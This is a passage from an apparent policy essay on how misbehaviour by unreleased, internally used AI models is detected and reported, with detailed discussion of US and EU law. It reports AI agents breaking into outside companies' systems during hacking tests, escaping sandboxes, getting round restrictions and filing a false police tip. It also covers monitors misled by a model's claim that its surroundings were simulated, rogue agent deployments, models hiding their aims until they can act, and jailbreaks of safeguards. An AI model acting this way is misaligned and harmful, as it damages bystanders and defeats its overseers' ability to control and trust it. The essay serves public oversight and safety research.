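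Anthropic at first reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The software site's automatic defences had removed the malicious package, but Anthropic learned of the attack only from its own records. Those records had existed since the attacks, and a search found all three cases within two days, so most of the delay came from nobody looking. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Automated systems had generally reviewed only a sample of their records afterwards.

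The first search was also incomplete, because the AI agents it relied on to find the relevant records missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across these runs in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. They found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January after trying and failing to abandon its task.

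Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from hacking tests, other evaluations, training and the work of subordinate agents. The records were not customers' conversations, so the search does not show how often such incidents happen in public use. A first pass picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others that were as serious.

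That is fairly reassuring about break-ins of this kind, but finding four known cases again is a weak test of whether a search would find unfamiliar ones. AI reviewers can also be misled. Some new monitors that Anthropic tested on the earlier incidents missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

The company's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 attack to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model usually continued and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents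 partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, so the July account described what happened but explained it poorly.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on random web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Claude filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a killing.

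The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found the message in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, so it seems not to have harmed the case. Anthropic published its account two days later. The date Anthropic first noticed the tip is not public, but detection took at most 81 days.

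The same disclosure described a model that submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) includes cases from both tests and internal use. The Philadelphia form task looks more like a test, since no employee wanted the form filled in. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

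### Whether public release would have revealed them sooner

Public users would probably have quickly discovered that the long-running model worked around restrictions. People often give coding agents tasks that run into a restriction, and some of them would have complained. But a small group of staff had already found the problem, so releasing the model would have added little except many more cases.

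Public use would be less likely to reveal the break-ins, because people use these models with safeguards that the evaluations left out. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it supplies with its products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside a hacking test. Users would then have to set the same kind of task more than 100 times as often to see as many attacks. OpenAI also has filters meant to stop such tasks from reaching the model.

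Anthropic ran its safeguards on the records of its first three incidents. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks, and the system that checks risky actions in Claude Code would have blocked two.

The tasks in internal testing also differ from those in public use. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to join these discussions, and OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the intrusion, but customers were not using it under anything like these conditions.

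Impossible tasks are common in ordinary work. One early sign of trouble at OpenAI came on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and tried to break into another system to get them. Anthropic later simulated coding and data tasks that a model could finish only by testing or breaking out of its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. These rates are probably higher than in real use, because Anthropic designed the tests to provoke bad behaviour. But they suggest that the public could encounter milder forms of the same behaviour without asking a model to hack anything.

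Believing it was being tested seems to have made Mythos 5 behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, it took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and in every one of those runs it described at least part of the situation as fake. It was right in the simulation, but in the real incident the same conclusion helped it justify attacking a real company. Models seldom mistake ordinary public conversations for tests, so public use would rarely create or reveal this danger.

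Outside testers with limited access are better able to find dangerous behaviour, because they often get models without the usual safeguards. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It did not wait for a public release or for the developer to search its records.

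Public use could already have revealed the behaviour behind the false tip. Haiku 4.5 visited the police site nine months after its release, and Willison (2025) was quoting from its system card on 15 October 2025. A person who asks a model to fill in a form usually knows which form it is and may notice if the model sends something false. No one had asked for this form to be filled in, and the recipient took the message for spam. More public use would be a poor way to detect this, since false messages from customers' agents could end up in spam folders too.

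### Incidents that nobody has found

The victims were not very good at detecting these incidents. Hugging Face was well placed to notice its intrusion, because it is a technology company with its own AI-assisted security and the intruder left records of about 17,600 actions. The two companies that Anthropic first reached had missed much smaller attacks, and the Philadelphia police had no reason to look through their spam. Even Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to learn which models had attacked it. OpenAI had an alert of its own but could not connect it with the intrusion until it had Hugging Face's findings.

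Most of the other discoveries followed from that one. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search for similar cases, and the preparations for METR's review then uncovered the January incident. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the company would still have had a security problem to investigate, but Anthropic might not have begun its search in July, and OpenAI might never have published the warning signs from May and June. Incidents that affect outsiders are therefore probably over-represented among publicly known incidents.

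The detection times in the table are also biased towards short delays, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. The study of drug withdrawals has the same bias, since it could include recent drugs only if regulators had acted quickly. At the end of July, Anthropic's longest known delay was three to four months. A few weeks later it was about seven months, because the company had found an older case.

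The table's entries also don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic have more of these incidents than other developers, because a company that had never searched its evaluation records would have none to disclose. Even a company that has searched and published may leave things out. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions researchers who said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites the company had not disclosed. Some of these may be among the public web services that OpenAI described in July without naming. OpenAI said then that its agents had used those services without breaking into them, which outsiders can't easily check without the agents' records.

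## What outsiders can learn about a model that is not released

When ChatGPT became sycophantic in April 2025, anyone with an account could type in a terrible business idea and see whether the model praised it. Public release makes such checks easy. Outsiders can try requests the developer never thought of, repeat experiments others describe, compare a new version with an old one, and collect cases from many users. They don't have the developer's logs or a count of the tasks people gave the model, and they can seldom read its full written reasoning. They can therefore show that a released model does something, but usually not how often it does it.

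If the developer keeps the model in-house, outsiders can't do any of this, and may not even know that the model exists. An employee might leak a screenshot of an internal model deleting files, but nobody outside could run the same request to see whether it happened again. Regulators also lose sources of information that don't depend on the developer's cooperation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists several, including the launch itself, users' complaints, independent research and press coverage. None of them covers an internal model unless it does something outside the company, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

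### Model 2

The public knows about Anthropic's Model 2 only because the company described it. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has a model to release, and the August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The blogger Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic published that edition on 14 August, so Model 2 had probably existed for at least a month before outsiders heard of it. Anthropic also described a Model 1, which is similar to the Mythos models and which it does not expect to use widely even internally.

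Anthropic's figures leave it unclear how capable Model 2 is. On a general index of AI capabilities it is 1.5 points ahead, which Zvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Zvi guesses that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic did not give it general skills that aren't needed for internal work. He may be right, but Model 2's 8-point lead over Mythos Preview on the researcher test may not mean much, since Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower than Mythos Preview despite being newer.

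Outside researchers could run their own tests on a public model, but for Model 2 they have only Anthropic's assessment. Axios quotes the company as saying it is "less confident" in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

Outsiders can still learn from company risk reports. Zvi was sceptical of them at first, but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed several alarming things that it could have kept quiet. In one case, unrestricted agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's report also made public a lapse in bioweapon filters on contractors' chats, which The Next Web covered. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

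Readers can't tell what a company left out of a published report, so it helps if someone else has seen the full version. Anthropic (2025) showed METR the passages it had removed from the public version of a pilot report and asked whether removing them was appropriate. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which could also add to the risk. It recommended surveying more staff about how they use the models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but according to Zvi it had not.

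### What the law requires

None of the three main laws on advanced AI models (the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) appears to have required Anthropic to tell the public about Model 2. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the AI Act's Code of Practice, which sets out in detail how developers can comply with the Act.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
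|---|---|---|---|
| Does internal use count? | Probably, but nobody has tested this | Yes, if it is "extensive" | Yes, if it is "extensive" |
| Regular information about internal models | A general description of the company's safety procedures | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Summaries of risk assessments every three months |
| Incidents that a company must report | Serious harm, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophes | Much the same as California |
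| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| What the public sees | Little beyond what the company publishes | The company's safety framework, and an anonymised yearly report on incidents from 2027 | The company's safety framework |

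Whether the EU AI Act covers internal models depends on how several of its definitions combine. The Act applies to an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use. For general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, it refers only to placing a model "on the market". But a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concludes that this would cover most internal models in operational use. However, the Act may not apply to Model 2 if Anthropic's staff use it only in the United States.

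Even if the Act applies, European officials would learn little about an internal model, because companies don't have to submit the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results until they place the model on the market. The Code does require companies to report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life. The Commission's power to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026.

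California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines deployment as giving a model to a third party, so a developer has to publish a report on a new model only when outsiders get access. Large developers must also assess whether their internal use of a model could lead to a catastrophe, including by the model evading human oversight. They have to review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Because the law does not define "extensively", a developer can go from using a model in a few experiments to using it for much of its research without anyone deciding that the use has become extensive.

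According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, developers send summaries of the assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. The office receives no test data and cannot independently check the summaries. The California Legislature also exempted the summaries from public-records requests and told the office to show them only to staff with a specific need to know. Anthropic may well have told California about Model 2 before August, but the public has no way to find out.

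Summaries can also go out of date quickly. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to more internal tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company decides for itself whether the changes are large enough to disclose. Developers have a reason to keep each version of a publicly released model stable, because customers build products on it. With a model used only inside the company, there may be no clear point at which it becomes a new model.

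RAISE, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses nearly the same wording as SB 53. Its main addition is a register that large developers must join before they develop or operate an advanced model in New York. A regulator may need information about a company's internal models to know whether the law covers that company, but can't demand the information until it knows. The register addresses this problem by identifying the companies, though not their internal models. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a developer may soon have to report to several states.

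### Why California received no report about Hugging Face

The definition of a critical safety incident in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has four parts.

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
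- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

A senior official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026). Nobody had been hurt, and OpenAI's agents had been taking part in a test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, thought it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

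The break-in might well have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code, since OpenAI already sold at least one of the models involved. But even if OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, the Code would not have required anyone to publish the report.

A lower threshold would not have produced earlier reports of Anthropic's break-ins either, because California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic took months to discover the break-ins. A developer that never searches its records can comply with the deadline indefinitely, like the device maker that had two years of unreviewed service records.

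A lack of reports is weak evidence that a company has had no incidents. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made this point about several companies that had disclosed nothing, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Meta has since disclosed that its agents also acted without authorisation.

### The proposal for adverse-event reporting

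The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of academics wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025, had recommended a broader system of adverse-event reporting for AI, similar to those for medicine and transport. Developers would have to report harms, and users could do so voluntarily. The state would start with a short list of clearly defined harms and revise it with experience. The group hoped that regulators would learn from these reports which existing rules needed updating.

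Under California's SB 53, members of the public can report incidents through the same state portal as developers, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains, though the office has to review only the developers' reports. The main difficulty is that the law covers so few kinds of harm. FAERS and VAERS, the US reporting systems for drugs and vaccines, became useful because they accept many kinds of suspected harm, most of them far less serious than a catastrophe, and hundreds of such reports can reveal a pattern. California's definition of an incident excludes nearly all the minor cases that might warn of a major one.

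The proposal also gets fewer reports from outsiders when a model is internal. Only the developer's staff can use the model, so no outside users can complain about it, and people it harms may not know that a model was the cause. That leaves largely the developer's own reports, and the equivalent reports in medicine are often late or in the wrong category, even when the law is strict.

California is now reconsidering its rules. In August OpenAI called for amendments to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting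 and independent testing during training and development as well as after release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Independent testing during development would matter most for a model like Model 2, because outsiders would examine it even if the company never released it. Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for organisations that would check AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. But the wider reporting and compulsory checks are still recommendations.

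*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step that will generate evidence for later laws. It also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If the state keeps its current threshold, its first yearly report, due in 2027, could leave out every break-in that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

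### METR's pilot at four companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the complete written reasoning that the public seldom sees. Each also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

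METR assessed each company over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, instead of waiting for a particular model to be released. This kind of assessment can cover models that the developer never intends to release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the approach as much more promising for judging misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public launch.

METR wanted to know whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected these limits to weaken within months as models improved.

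Even though METR had this access, the companies had privately told it about only two of the 44 incidents now in its catalogue. METR could not rule out that the companies had failed to notice or report much more severe incidents.

The terms also gave the companies ways to keep bad news private. A company could leave without announcement at any time before it approved the publication of its confidential information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. The companies could also remove or anonymise any of their own unpublished information. METR promised to point this out only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says it noted every omission important to its conclusions, but had to leave out some interesting supporting details.

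Unlike in some of METR's earlier work, the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response. METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The overall conclusions may well be sound, but the lack of criticism of a company is not good evidence that it did well.

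The report appeared on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. By then Anthropic had published a good deal about Mythos Preview. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Investigators and government testers

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board the agents used to communicate, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI could have worked this out from Hugging Face's records alone. But the investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, the questions on which it had most to lose from an independent answer.

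Outsiders may also learn about an unreleased model from government testers. The UK AI Security Institute examined Mythos 5 and published what the model had done on the live internet, so such testing can inform the public as well as the government. However, the institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. This would go much further than SB 53, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies two weaknesses. The department would need to know which companies to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would apply only when the model was deployed outside the company.

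### Employees who speak out

An employee can reveal a model that no outsider knows to ask about. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees. An engineer who sees a model evade a restriction during an ordinary bug fix would probably not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report lawbreaking.

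The amendments also removed protections for contractors. This matters because Anthropic's contractors were the people using its models during the eleven months when the bioweapon filters were off. RAISE has no equivalent protections for anyone.

Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Statements like this show that people with inside knowledge are worried, but they rarely contain enough detail about a particular model for anyone to check them.

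### Questions from Congress

On 10 August 2026, members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins. The 29 signatories of the letter to OpenAI also wanted hearings (Reuters, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). In a similar letter, members asked Anthropic for the logs of its three incidents (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026). Both companies replied, but neither released its logs.

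On 2 September, Casar (2026), a Democrat from Texas, sent Anthropic a list of questions that it had not fully answered. They included:

- how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, and whether Anthropic had told any government body, affected party or the public;
- which of the company's internal systems a compromised model could reach;
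- which models, dates and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs it had searched covered, and whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents;
- whether anyone had warned the company of the risk or noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July;
- how one model had tried to obtain money, and how close it came to succeeding.

Several of these questions are about the figures that outsiders most need. One such figure is the number of times internal models left their containers, which outsiders could use to calculate a rate if they also knew how many tasks the models performed. Whether there were only three incidents was also a good question, since Anthropic found a fourth.

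Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents, because nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. OpenAI had given outside investigators some access, but Casar complained in his letter to the company that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release.

Companies can decline to answer letters like these. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but individual members can't. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the Hugging Face attack and has legal powers to demand documents, though an investigation of one attack may reveal little about other internal models.

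## Whether to release a model in order to learn about it

If Anthropic released Model 2, outsiders could test it themselves instead of waiting for answers to a congressman's letter, but they would also be exposed to anything dangerous it did. People who agree about how much public use reveals can still disagree about whether that justifies a release, because they differ over who should bear the risk and where the worst danger lies.

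### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a model, learns from how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI once expected AI to jump from toy problems to changing the world in a single step, in which case experience with today's models would teach the company little about the one that made the jump. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, bases the policy on OpenAI's current view that AI will instead advance through a series of gradually more useful systems, so experience with each can prepare the company and society for the next.

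The policy is also based on the limits of testing. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," OpenAI wrote in July 2026. Tests before release missed the sycophancy of GPT-4o, and a 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview. But the example OpenAI gave was the long-running model that often tried to get around restrictions, and the company found that problem while a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring. This is good evidence for giving people access gradually and being ready to pause, but weak evidence about public release, since the public never had the model.

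A developer can also learn about a fault without removing it. OpenAI trained the long-running model to remember its instructions better. After its replay test, OpenAI reported that new safeguards caught more of the bad actions, but it gave no figure for how often the model still attempted them.

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems were similar enough. The article quoting him, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), is mainly about Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who objected to how the company now describes its 2019 release of GPT-2. OpenAI first gave some news outlets a limited demonstration, then released a partial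 version, and released the full model months later. In 2025 it presented this as caution out of proportion to the model's abilities. Brundage replied that releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing the lessons was iterative deployment. He worried that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that it would keep releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

If Brundage is right about GPT-2, iterative deployment doesn't require a quick public release. OpenAI's 2025 post also allows for alternatives. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

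### The case against delay

The essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that delaying a model's public release can make the world less safe. A company uses an AI internally to build a more capable successor, and the first AI's goals shape the second's. Once a successor could take over from humans, the essay argues, people would probably fail to prevent its public release. It might fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre its opponents or escape, and competition would push the company to release it. A safety check just before public release would therefore come too late. A long delay would also leave a few people in control of the most powerful AI, while the public and most officials would know only older models.

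Most of this argument is about power. An AI could corrupt its successor, and secrecy could concentrate power, whether or not ordinary users are good at noticing faults. The essay's more modest claims about detection are that public use shows what a model can really do, helps people understand the risks, and gives outside safety researchers better models to study. It also includes a guess, without evidence, that limited release misses most of the benefits of public release.

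The two sets of claims also fit together less well than they seem to. The essay's main concern is a model that tampers with its successor. Public release would be a poor way to detect such tampering, though it might alert people to how capable AI has become.

An obvious reply is that if internal use is the main danger, companies should slow it down. The essay largely agrees. It objects to delaying public release while development and internal use continue at full speed. For models that can nearly automate AI research, it recommends that companies release them publicly before using them in that research, the order Patel proposed.

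The essay's author also worries that rivals could use a public model for their own AI research, or train models on its answers, which would speed up the race. The author calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release, but thinks the benefits probably outweigh it. The author also accepts that internal use may help a company assess a model's alignment, and that delaying release could be a useful step towards delaying development, and is "far from confident" that policies which delay release do more harm than good.

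### Dangers before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made the related argument that models can do harm before release, because criminals could steal them, employees could misuse them, and the models themselves could pursue goals that nobody intended. Companies and testers, including METR, had concentrated on checking models just before release, as if AI, like a car or a toy, could hurt people only after it was sold.

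Something like the last of these has since happened. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so it would never have had a pre-release check.

METR proposed earlier testing, better security, monitoring of internal use and more disclosure. It did not ask companies to release models sooner, and its argument gives them little reason to. Releasing a model doesn't make it harder to steal or stop employees from misusing it, and release lets outsiders misuse it too. Public release does let outsiders check what a company discloses, although independent testers with good access could do some of that.

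### Consent and harms that cannot be undone

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry would be allowed to do this. This overstates the contrast, since drug and device companies also learn about many harms from paying customers. But a regulator has usually reviewed their products first, and trial patients have agreed to take part after hearing about the risks. Accepting a chatbot's terms of service is much weaker consent, and the volunteer whom an AI agent attacked in a blog post had not accepted any such terms.

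Keeping a model in-house doesn't solve the problem of consent. METR complained that companies developing powerful models in secret put people at risk without their "knowledge or consent", and neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police had agreed to take part in a test. The lack of consent is a reason to disclose risks and protect bystanders whether or not a model is released.

The amount of harm done before the first report depends on how often users report it. If they report 6% of occurrences, an average of about 17 will happen by the first report. If they report one in 1,000, the average will be 1,000. Releasing the model more slowly doesn't change these averages, because it delays the harm and the first report equally. It is reasonable to accept 17 cases of a coding model deleting tests in order to discover the fault, but not 17 attempts to make a biological weapon. A developer therefore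 has to rely on testing and safeguards for harms of that kind.

A developer can at least withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

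Withdrawing a model stops further use but doesn't undo its earlier effects. A criminal who used the model to steal passwords still has them, and a rival keeps any model it has trained on the withdrawn model's answers. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model. METR adds that even an unused model remains a danger as long as someone could steal it, which makes training less reversible than offering access through a company's servers.

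The risk of misuse is the best argument for delaying release, at least for a while. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding back a dangerous model probably reduces misuse in the short term, but its author is unsure whether it does so over the following one to five years. Public release also helps defenders, and a long delay could leave society less prepared for a sudden jump in the capabilities available to everyone. The usefulness of a delay therefore depends on what defenders do with the time.

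### A model that waits

A model with hidden aims might behave well until it had a good opportunity to act on them, so wider use might not expose those aims as it would a drug's side effects. A drug that gives one patient in 1,000 a rash will do so whether or not a doctor is watching, and more patients will mean more rashes. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepted that a model could in principle avoid doing anything noticeable for many months, even after public release. If a model did this, its clean record would be worthless as evidence and could do harm by persuading people to give it more freedom.

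Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models had dangerous hidden aims. It believes these models lacked the skill to hide such aims consistently across a huge number of uses, so some of them would have revealed signs of them. Because it has seen no such signs, it concludes that its training methods tend not to produce models with dangerous hidden aims. This is one of the better arguments for public release, because a model that is almost good enough at deception is more likely to be exposed in a billion conversations than in a few million.

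But the argument works only if models improve in small steps. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between earlier releases. The argument would also become weaker if companies kept several generations in-house, since the next public model might be the first that was good at waiting to misbehave. Once a model can wait indefinitely, having more users won't help reveal its misbehaviour. Developers would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model misbehaving, such as studies of its internal activity, which they can gather without releasing it.

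### What Project Glasswing's partners could reveal

Limited release seems an obvious compromise, and Project Glasswing is the best-known example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes the decision not to release the model publicly largely to its hacking skills, which could help attackers as much as defenders. Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

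The partners' use of the model revealed a great deal about what it could do. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first month or so. Anthropic also used the model to search free, publicly available software. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as it had judged.

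The partners revealed much less about the model's own behaviour. Early outside users reported no serious incidents, while Anthropic's monitors found a few dozen in internal use. Anthropic's terms restricted partners to cybersecurity, so nobody could learn how the model would treat a lonely teenager or a patient asking about a drug. Partners who wanted to defend their own software also had little reason to attack the model's safeguards. Anthropic continued to rely on its public models for some of its work on misuse, including paying outsiders to find weaknesses in its safeguards.

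Anthropic had chosen partners for their importance as defenders. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partner organisations in June, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. A programme designed to detect misbehaviour would select partners for variety instead. It might include schools, clinics, small businesses, speakers of many languages and people paid to misuse the model, and would let them all publish what they found.

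Outsiders also had to take many of the results on trust. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding details and that almost none of the flaws had been fixed. Some of the secrecy was justified, because describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But partners could publish most reports of the model itself misbehaving without endangering anyone's software.

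Schneier's complaint about fixes is also relevant to how much the delay achieved. By 22 May, software maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the rest were still within the 90 days usually allowed for a fix before a flaw becomes public, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had a limited head start.

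### Fable 5's first three days

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. A week later it released Fable 5, having decided that its new safeguards were good enough. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards for many kinds of request, and had not found one. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

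The government's order came three days after the release. According to InfoQ (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning to the White House from Amazon's security team, which had found a jailbreak.

Public release quickly exposed a weakness that extensive testing had missed. A longer limited release of Fable 5 might have exposed it too, because Amazon, which found the weakness, was a Glasswing partner and offers Fable 5 through its own cloud service. Glasswing itself couldn't have exposed it, because a limited release can reveal faults only in the version that partners receive, and Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview without Fable 5's new safeguards.

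Limited access has since become more common, partly because of the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations now use Mythos 5.2, while the public uses the same underlying model with more safeguards, as Fable 5.2. The two groups could in principle compare what they find.

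### Releasing in stages

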